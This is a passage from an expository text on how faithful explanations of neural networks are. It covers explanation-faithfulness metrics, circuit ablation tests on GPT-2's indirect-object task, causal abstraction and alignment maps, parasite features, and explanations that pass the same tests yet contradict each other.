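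Infidelity has trouble with both examples too, because no importance scores bring it to zero. Suppose the possible changes are deleting one word, deleting the other and deleting both, all equally likely. For "superb" and "moving", the score drops by 0, 0 and 1. To match the single deletions, each word needs an importance of 0, but to match the double deletion, the two must add up to 1. The best choice is one third for each word, which gives an infidelity of 1/9. For "not" and "bad", the drops are 1, 1 and 1, and the best choice is two thirds for each word, which also gives 1/9. Importance scores of this kind fit exactly only when each word makes a separate contribution, and here the effect of one word depends on the other.

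### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They construct a score for an input with four parts. The score is 20 when all four are present, and deleting a single part lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the part. They then compare three explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation highlights its two top-ranked parts.

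| Explanation | Importance of parts 1 to 4 | Parts highlighted | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A is best by infidelity, B by sufficiency and C by comprehensiveness. A's numbers exactly match the effects of deleting single parts, but parts 1 and 2 have a score of only 1 on their own, so A is the worst by sufficiency. Any two of the measures rank at least two of the explanations in opposite orders. The example doesn't depend on a strange score, because adding a part never lowers the score. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues also cite experiments in which measures of faithfulness disagreed.

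They attribute the disagreement to three choices that these measures conceal. Researchers choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the network's response to each one, and how to combine the judgments into a single number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form:

faithfulness = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here ν determines which comparisons are made, ℓ evaluates each one, and 𝒜 combines the results. For example, one measure evaluates responses the same way as comprehensiveness, but removes the highest-ranked parts in growing batches and averages the results. Another combines its results by taking the correlation between predicted and actual drops, so an explanation can score well even if all its predictions are ten times too large.

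Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well. A highlighted word isn't a definite claim, so people have to decide what it means before they can check it. In the first film review, "superb" was enough for a positive score but wasn't necessary for one. The argument is convincing for highlighted words, and it suggests that stating the claim in a sentence would be an easy improvement.

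All eight measures compare only the network's scores on different inputs, so an explanation could do well on all of them and still be wrong about how the network gets from input to score. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead require the network's internal computation to follow the explanation, but they treat this as a different idea of faithfulness.

### Reasons for refusing credit

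American lenders who refuse someone credit must give the "principal reasons", and official rules require these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that said this duty applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms, but the law and its official interpretation remain in force.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find these reasons when a complex model makes the decision. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It replaces the profile's factors with the applicant's one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The notice lists the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks possible notices in the same order as a particular measure of faithfulness,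 so one can ask whether the choices built into that measure suit the purpose.

A notice explains why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, so the natural reference profile is an applicant who only just qualifies. One example method in the official rules uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows a reference like this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every factor. Part of what that comparison explains is why the applicant isn't an excellent candidate, rather than why the lender refused the application.

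Deciding what to do is harder when factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history who uses most of their available credit. Together, these two factors add 4 to the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 each to short history and high credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

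Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. These two problems are the same as those in the "not bad" and "superb or moving" cases. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices helps to decide which reference to use, but not how to treat joint effects. A ranked list of separate reasons can't show that two factors acted together, though a notice could include that information.

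### Testing a circuit

Explanations of a network's internal parts face similar problems. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences that call for an indirect object. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because the correct answer is a single token and partly because the circuit behind it is already well studied.

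The model has 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads, which they describe as carrying out three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to direct attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

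The measure of performance was the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". This measure compares "Mary" with only one foil, "John". A circuit that explains why the model scored "Mary" above "John" need not explain why it predicted a name rather than some other word, and the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

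They tested the circuit by ablating all the other heads. They replaced each head's activation with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi…". The average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Let F(C) be the average score difference when only the circuit C is working normally, and F(M) the difference for the whole model M. The circuit had to meet three criteria:

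- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** If researchers remove any set of the circuit's heads from both C and M, the two should still have similar scores.
- **Minimality:** For each head in the circuit, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter.

The circuit did well on faithfulness, with a score within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of the model's performance. But this test compares only outputs, so it measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. It is also a sufficiency test, applied to attention heads instead of words, and it has the same weakness. If a model contains two circuits and either can perform the task alone, a researcher who finds only one will still get a perfect score.

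GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them matched the model's output at least as closely, but removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of heads with the same role, showed that it was incomplete.

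The full circuit passed those checks. However, 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test, so the researchers also searched for especially bad ones. Removing one subset they found left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the model's original score. On this hardest test, the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1% of the original score.

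Other experiments in the same study provide better evidence about the steps. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads that detect repetition pass on where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is. When they substituted activations from sentences with other names in the same positions, the score barely changed. When they altered the position information instead, the score fell almost as much as when they disrupted the heads that redirect attention. They also predicted that repeating "Mary" would confuse the model. When they added a sentence about the person in Mary's role, such as that she had a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Repeating "John" did not cause this confusion. The researchers admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

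The explanation is also incomplete because Wang and colleagues left the model's other main components, which transform information in place, running normally throughout. The model could no longer do the task when all of these components were ablated except those in the first layer. The 87% figure therefore applies to the 26 heads plus these components, whose role nobody had explained.

### How the method of removal changes the score

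Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed seven studies that tested claims about parts of language models and found that no two used the same method of ablation. They list six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or entire paths;
- which values to put in place of the original activations;
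- whether to do this at every position in the text;
- whether to start with a normal input and damage it, or start with an altered input and repair it;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They tested the circuit for indirect object identification and several other circuits, and found that seemingly minor changes to these choices often shifted the faithfulness score considerably.

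Some choices in an ablation test affect what it measures. Replacing a head's activation with zeros removes all its information, including that a name should come next. Replacing it with an average over sentences with other names keeps that last piece of information, so the circuit has less to compute on its own. Wang and colleagues described a circuit made of particular connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. The heads they kept could still interact through connections missing from their diagram, so they tested a larger circuit than the one they had described.

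Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' method, and that the method helps define the task the circuit has to perform. Shanklin reached a similar conclusion about highlighted words. The scores are still meaningful, but "87% faithful" is incomplete unless the researchers also say what they removed and what they put in its place.

### Better tests since then

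Researchers now often report several scores for a circuit. Barez and colleagues define three. If P is the model's performance on the behaviour in question, then:

necessity = 1 − P(without the circuit) / P(whole model)

sufficiency = P(circuit alone) / P(whole model)

specificity = effect of ablation on this behaviour / total effect on this and other behaviours

Higher scores are better on all three measures, including sufficiency, although lower scores are better on the sufficiency measure for highlighted words. By these formulas, the 26-head circuit had a sufficiency of 0.87, while the name mover heads alone had a necessity of about 0.05, because the backup heads replaced them. Specificity helps identify parts that every task depends on. Ablating such a part would stop the model from identifying indirect objects, much as disabling any one of many transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip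 stopped all three games.

Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of the same number of components. Benchmarks such as MIB, from 2025, test different circuit-finding methods on the same tasks, which makes their scores easier to compare. Some older scores could fall below 0 or exceed 1, but a 2026 version keeps them within that range. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

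These scores still measure outputs. Causal scrubbing, introduced in 2022, tests more of an explanation's claims about the steps. If a head passes on only the position of a repeated name, then replacing its activation with its activation on any other sentence that has a repeated name in that position should not change the behaviour. Researchers make all the swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is correct and check whether the behaviour is preserved. This extends Wang's experiment with names and positions to a whole explanation. Interchange interventions also use swaps, but they test whether the output changes in the way the explanation predicts.

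In its strict form, causal scrubbing treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues point out that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. An explanation can also pass the test while ruling out very little. If every detail of the input is supposed to matter to every part of the network, the test permits swaps only between identical inputs, which can't change anything.

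## When does a simple algorithm describe what a network computes?

Someone who says that a network adds by carrying the 1 is claiming that it follows an algorithm, a procedure with definite steps. But the network's activations aren't labelled, so a person has to decide which ones correspond to which step. With enough freedom in matching activations to steps, a person can make such a claim true of almost anything. Philosophers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

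### The rock that runs every program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton without inputs, a simple kind of program made up of a list of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because signals from its surroundings keep altering it. We can therefore label all its physical states in the odd-numbered minutes "A" and all those in the even-numbered minutes "B". Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. With different labels, it would run any other automaton of this kind.

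John Searle similarly claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it has the same structure as the program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he describes his target as the idea that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware. If rocks and walls run every program, running a program can't be what gives a brain a mind.

Chalmers answers that Putnam matched one run of the automaton rather than the automaton itself. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state with no label, whereas the automaton always goes from A to B. An automaton may also have rules for states it never reaches in a particular run, such as a rule that C leads to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules. Chalmers therefore requires the labels to also fit what the system would have done in a different state.

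This requirement is easy to meet. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton without inputs. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a fixed sequence, and a dial is a part that stays at whatever setting someone gives it. With the dial at 1, the clock's readings stand for the states in the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and so on until the readings cover every state.

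In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop rejects Chalmers's appeal to what would have happened under different conditions, but their dispute is about whether computation can account for minds. If Woodward is right about explanation, explaining a network requires answering what-if questions regardless of how that dispute is resolved.

Chalmers's solution was to treat each state of the program as having several components, and to also require that the physical system have a part for each component and that these parts affect one another as the components do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this idea with a more precise theory of what it means for two causal structures to match.

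### Matching interventions

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and we can intervene on it by overriding a rule and fixing a variable at some value. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if interventions on the two have matching effects:

τ(result of L after intervention i) = result of H after intervention ω(i)

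Here τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result with τ, we must get the same values as when we translate the intervention with ω and then run the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. An animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. Two diamonds and two smiling faces call for "yes", and so do two different shapes and two different faces. Two diamonds and two different faces call for "no". Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

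1. Check whether the first two objects are the same.
2. Check whether the last two objects are the same.
3. Answer "yes" if both checks had the same result, and "no" otherwise.

They also give a small network that does the task. With objects coded as 0 or 1, its four inputs are x₁ to x₄, and its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

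The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. If the first two objects are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The next layer and the output are

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". To compare the network with the algorithm, we match step 1 to h₁ and h₂, which we read as "same" when they are equal. We match step 2 to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The four values in the second hidden layer don't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

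In the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second pair matches. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "no".

Now we run the network on (0, 0, 1, 0), record h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0, and put those two values into the run on (1, 0, 1, 1). This is an interchange intervention, which replaces internal values with the values they would have had on another input. The first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). The output is ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which means "yes".

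The algorithm predicts this "yes" because we kept "different" for the first pair and imported "different" for the second, so the checks agree. The result is good evidence because the network answers "no" to each input on its own, so the intervention can't have produced "yes" by copying the other input's answer.

Researchers summarise many such tests as interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output / all interventions tried

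The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to copy the first pair's values from one input into another and 256 ways to copy the second pair's. The network and the algorithm agree in all 512 cases, so the accuracy is 100%. Random guessing would score about 50% on a task with two possible answers.

This perfect score holds only for a limited range of inputs. If the inputs can be any numbers, the network outputs "no" for (200, 0, 1, 0), although both pairs differ. It makes this mistake whenever both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

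### When neurons are the wrong variables

In that network, each step of the algorithm has its own neurons because people chose the weights by hand. Training rarely gives each step its own neurons. Geiger and other researchers trained a network on the same task and found no set of neurons that matched the algorithm's steps.

In the previous chapter's example, a layer holds a + b and a − b instead of a and b, so copying one activation from another input cannot replace b alone. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0 on the first input, so the two activations are (1, 1), and a = 0 and b = 1 on the second, so they are (1, −1). We want to give the first input the second input's value of b without changing a. Copying the first activation changes nothing, and copying the second changes both a and b. But we can recover a and b by taking half the sum and half the difference of the activations, replace b, and convert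 back. This gives (2, 0), which is what the layer would hold if a and b were both 1.

An alignment map does this conversion. It translates activations into new variables, which researchers match to the algorithm's variables. The map must be reversible so that researchers can intervene on the new variables and then convert them back into activations. Researchers usually find the map by training it. In distributed alignment search, a program adjusts the map until interchange interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure the accuracy on interventions not used in training. With this method, Geiger and others found that rotating the space of activations in a layer was enough to reveal the two same-or-different checks in their trained network.

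Alignment maps can also be too permissive. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks whether the first pair of inputs is the same, never uses the result, and computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. This circuit does not seem to run the three-step algorithm. Yet we can recover the missing check on the second pair by comparing the unused result with the final answer, and with these new variables the circuit counts as running the algorithm. But to make the first pair count as "different", we have to replace the formula for the final answer, because overwriting the unused result would not change that answer.

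### Every algorithm on every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment map, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

- There are at most as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers, which is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
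- In every layer, some activations would lead the network to give each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

The proof relies on the fact that a single real number can hold an unlimited amount of information in its decimal places. Since every input produces different activations in a layer, an alignment map can convert them into new variables that each identify the entire input. The input determines the value of every step in the algorithm, so one new variable is enough to represent each step.

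Interchange interventions then produce mixtures in which one variable identifies one input and the remaining variables identify another. No ordinary input produces such a mixture, so the map's designer can choose which activations the map converts it back into. The designer works out the algorithm's answer and chooses activations that make the network give the same one. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so there are always enough to choose from. The network passes every test, but the designer has put the algorithm into the map, much as Putnam put the automaton into his labels for the rock.

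The small network above fails the condition about different activations, because inputs that begin with (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden layers. Suppose an algorithm first stores x₁ and then compares it with the other inputs. Importing x₁ from (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 0) should change the answer from "yes" to "no". But the two inputs have the same hidden activations, so no map can produce this change. Networks that discard information can therefore fall outside the theorem. Transformers generally meet the condition, at least before training. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

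Such a map could exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained neural networks to serve as maps. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. In models with random weights, which could not do the task, the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network does the task correctly.

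The maps also worked on test sentences that were not in their training data, so they had not simply memorised their training examples. Accuracy was low, however, when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. The maps had apparently learned something general about where names occur in a sentence, but only for names from training.

The complexity of the map also mattered. For the largest model, with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 training steps. Maps with one or two layers worked perfectly only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. A match with a simple map therefore seems to reveal something about what the network has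 learned, unlike a match with a complicated one.

### Should researchers allow only simple maps?

One response is to require natural maps. Chalmers had already considered this for the rock, and saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would rule out Putnam's labels. A more definite proposal for neural networks is to allow only linear maps (including rotations), which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add up the results. Each neuron also starts by adding up weighted activations, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract.

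Allowing only linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map can't contain an arbitrary table of answers. But this restriction may hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a pattern and its position in the pattern's size. Linear maps can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in a large pretrained language model where a variable of an algorithm is stored non-linearly, but researchers who look only with linear maps are unlikely to find one.

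Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, uses a related idea to argue that the old arguments fail on grounds of computational complexity. Whoever labels the rock's states has to work out the program's run beforehand, so using the rock saves them no work.

It is hard to decide how much accuracy justifies a given amount of complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to read a property such as a word's grammatical role from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the property itself instead of revealing what the network has stored. Researchers proposed several controls, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise, but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case because the accuracy of these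 maps followed the model's performance, but they admit that they can't justify this preference formally.

A practical compromise would be to train the same kind of map on the trained network and on a copy with random weights. If both maps reach 100%, the score doesn't show what training produced. This comparison doesn't determine how much to penalize a map for complexity, but it would have immediately revealed this problem with the eight-layer maps.

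### Dormant pathways

Simple maps can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their toy network has three hidden neurons. One copies the input but has no effect on the output. Another could affect the output but is always 0. The third passes the input to the output.

Suppose the dormant neuron connects to the output with a weight of 2 and the working neuron with a weight of 1. On an input of 1, the first, dormant and working neurons hold (1, 0, 1), and the output is 1. On an input of 3, they hold (3, 0, 3), and the output is 3. A researcher runs the network on 1 and imports the change from the second run along the diagonal between the first two neurons, leaving the working neuron unchanged. The first neuron differs by 2 between the runs and the dormant neuron by 0, so the change along the diagonal adds 1 to each.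 The neurons now hold (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Replacing the working neuron's value with 3 would have produced the same output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the researcher seems to have found where the network keeps the input but has activated a pathway it doesn't normally use.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the paper it answers, which suggests that the dispute is more about interpretation than mathematics. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu's group argued that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. For example, a network might store a value in two neurons and later read only one of them. The best single direction for that value would then include a part that doesn't affect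 the output, but finding that part would not prove that the whole direction is an illusion.

Wu's group seems right that an intervention can be sound even if part of it has no effect, but in the toy network the part that does have an effect is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks that can tell these cases apart. The first is to remove the part that doesn't affect later layers and intervene along what remains. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. The second is to measure how much activity along the remaining direction varies across ordinary inputs. In the toy network, only the dormant neuron remains, and it is 0 on every input, so importing its value does nothing. If a network instead stores a value in two neurons but uses only one of them, intervening on that neuron alone still works.

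### Features that feed on two others

*Parasite Features* describes a more general problem that doesn't require a dormant pathway. A competent language model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". Suppose someone proposes an algorithm that writes "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. We would expect this algorithm to fail any reasonable test.

Suppose that one direction in the model's activations records gender, with −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and has no effect on the verb. Another direction controls the verb, which is singular when the value is below 0 and plural when it is above. The two values are (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". If we take the activations for "the man" and replace their component along the diagonal with the one from "the woman", each value rises by 2, giving (0, 1), and the model writes "are". This makes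 it look as though gender controls the number of the verb. The diagonal combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with one that controls the output, and only the alignment map connects the two. Such a combination has been called a parasite feature.

They proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output, and they proved a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model Pythia 1B, they found a map that supported the absurd rule about gender. No researcher would have believed that rule, so the result misled no one, but another experiment used an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed.

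That experiment tested addition in Llama 3.1 8B, another language model, which gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. A benchmark had suggested that the model might compute a variable for whether to carry the 1. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 doesn't, so if the model has such a variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find one. A slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the resulting numbers, made it possible to produce the change.

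Further checks by Sutter and colleagues in the same 2026 study suggest that Llama doesn't carry the 1, the method Claude said it used, although these interventions alone might suggest that it does. Within the two-number space that the map had found, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the direction that changed the answer was at right angles to it. For ordinary grammatical agreement, where singular subjects do lead to singular verbs, the two directions were aligned. When the researchers removed both numbers from the activations, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use those numbers to add, but it isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss.

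The same kind of map could also make the information about carrying shift the answer by amounts other than 10. As an easy control, researchers in other studies could test their method on an algorithm that nobody believes the network uses. If that algorithm scores nearly as high as the one they propose, the high score is weak evidence for their proposal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine another warning sign. A direction is only part of a layer's activations, so it seems that importing it should change the output no more than importing all of them would. But on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, directions found by distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as importing everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, approximately,

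effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

as long as the part and the rest are at right angles. In one small model that judged film reviews, the learned part just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole did. The rest must therefore have moved it back by about twice the effect of the whole.

The training method largely accounts for this excess. It usually rewards larger effects without limit, so it selects directions whose effects the rest of the activations would normally counteract. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training goal, to match the effect of importing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. Interchange-intervention accuracy can hide the excess because it measures whether an answer changed, not how strongly. They propose reporting the effect of importing the whole state alongside that of the learned part, which takes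 little work and no training.

### Does the network use the variable, and can it be wrong?

Philosophers of mind offer a different kind of restriction, on what counts as representing something. Geiger and colleagues take three criteria from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding, one of their number. A part of a system represents a property in a task only if:

- the part carries information about the property;
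- the system uses that information to perform the task;
- the part can misrepresent the property.

In the small network, h₃ and h₄ meet all three. They carry information about whether the second pair matches, and the network needs this information to answer. If we set h₃ to 1 when the second pair matches, the network treats the two objects as different and usually answers wrongly as a result. With 0/1 inputs, it always answers wrongly.

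The requirement of use fits the problem cases well. A language model with random weights keeps information about the order of the names, but it can't perform the task, so it can't be using the information for that purpose. In the agreement example, the direction for gender also carries information that the model doesn't use to choose between "is" and "are". But researchers introduced interchange interventions largely to test for use, and parasite features pass that test. Researchers therefore need additional evidence, such as what happens when they remove the supposed variable.

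The requirement about misrepresentation is hard to apply because whether a network has made an error depends on which algorithm we use to describe it. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the three-step algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it treats as the same although they differ. A slightly different algorithm, with an exception for that pair, matches the network perfectly and implies no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler three-step algorithm even though it fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might prefer it because simpler algorithms tend to predict more, which makes the criterion depend partly on prediction.

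### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps. They agree that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since we could in principle use the map to control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. People usually want to know what a network will do with untried inputs or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

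Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-step algorithm. If the child can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect them to manage the task with arrows too. If they fail, we would conclude that the step we called "same" covered only a limited set of things, such as faces.

An algorithm can support such a prediction only if new inputs reach the right step in the right form. With arrows, whatever part of the child's mind represents "the last two are the same" must take the correct value without anyone adjusting the map. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect this, because its designer chose the correspondence separately for each known case. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may often do better because they are closer to how networks work, but they expect the right restriction on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

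There is some evidence that this works. Geiger's group describes a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables in language models. These variables helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a task about whether a price lies between two others might switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

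In the 2025 Pythia study, the powerful maps failed a test of this kind, which used unfamiliar names. Such a failure may mean that the model doesn't use the algorithm on the new inputs, or that it does but the map was trained on too few examples to locate the algorithm correctly. Training the map on a wider range of names and testing it on others would help to distinguish these two causes.

Claude's story about carrying the 1 showed that correctly predicting ordinary outputs isn't enough. An algorithm also has to predict the results of new interventions. If Llama used the two numbers found by the map to decide when to carry, removing them should have made many tens digits wrong, but hardly any were.

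## What follows if incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Two explanations can pass every test researchers run and still contradict each other. Philosophers then say the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so no experiment can favour one over the other.

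Having several explanations is often harmless because they answer different questions. Explanations of a cash register at different levels of Marr's scheme don't compete. The two explanations of the Indian famine don't compete either, because they explain different contrasts. But "Claude carries the 1" and "Claude uses two parallel paths" conflict, because both describe, at the same level of detail, how the model gets the same answer.

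In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts of this kind. They fixed the behaviour to be explained and the way of simplifying it, then counted two explanations as incompatible if the explanations proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Different algorithms are the clearer case, because a network could run one algorithm in two places at once.

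### Every explanation of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1, then rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately for A without B and for B without A, and outputs 1 if either holds. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively for explanations rather than use methods that find only one.

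They first ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates (simple operations such as AND and OR) that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent each algorithm's steps. Not counting any mapping contained in a larger one, they found 159 mappings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

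Many of the readings differ very little. Suppose one neuron computes "A or B", another computes "A and B", and the output neuron is active only when the first is on and the second is off. The output neuron could be computing "the first is on and the second is not" or "exactly one of them is on". These readings disagree only when the first neuron is off and the second is on, which no input can cause. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and several pairs differ only in this way. A researcher could often separate such readings by setting the neurons directly to the combination that inputs can't produce and checking the output.

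There are therefore fewer seriously different explanations than the huge totals suggest. But two algorithms got perfect scores, so these tests don't always select a single explanation. The tests do exclude many candidates. In another network of the same size, the researchers tried all 56 exclusive-or formulas up to a certain depth, and only four had a valid mapping.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

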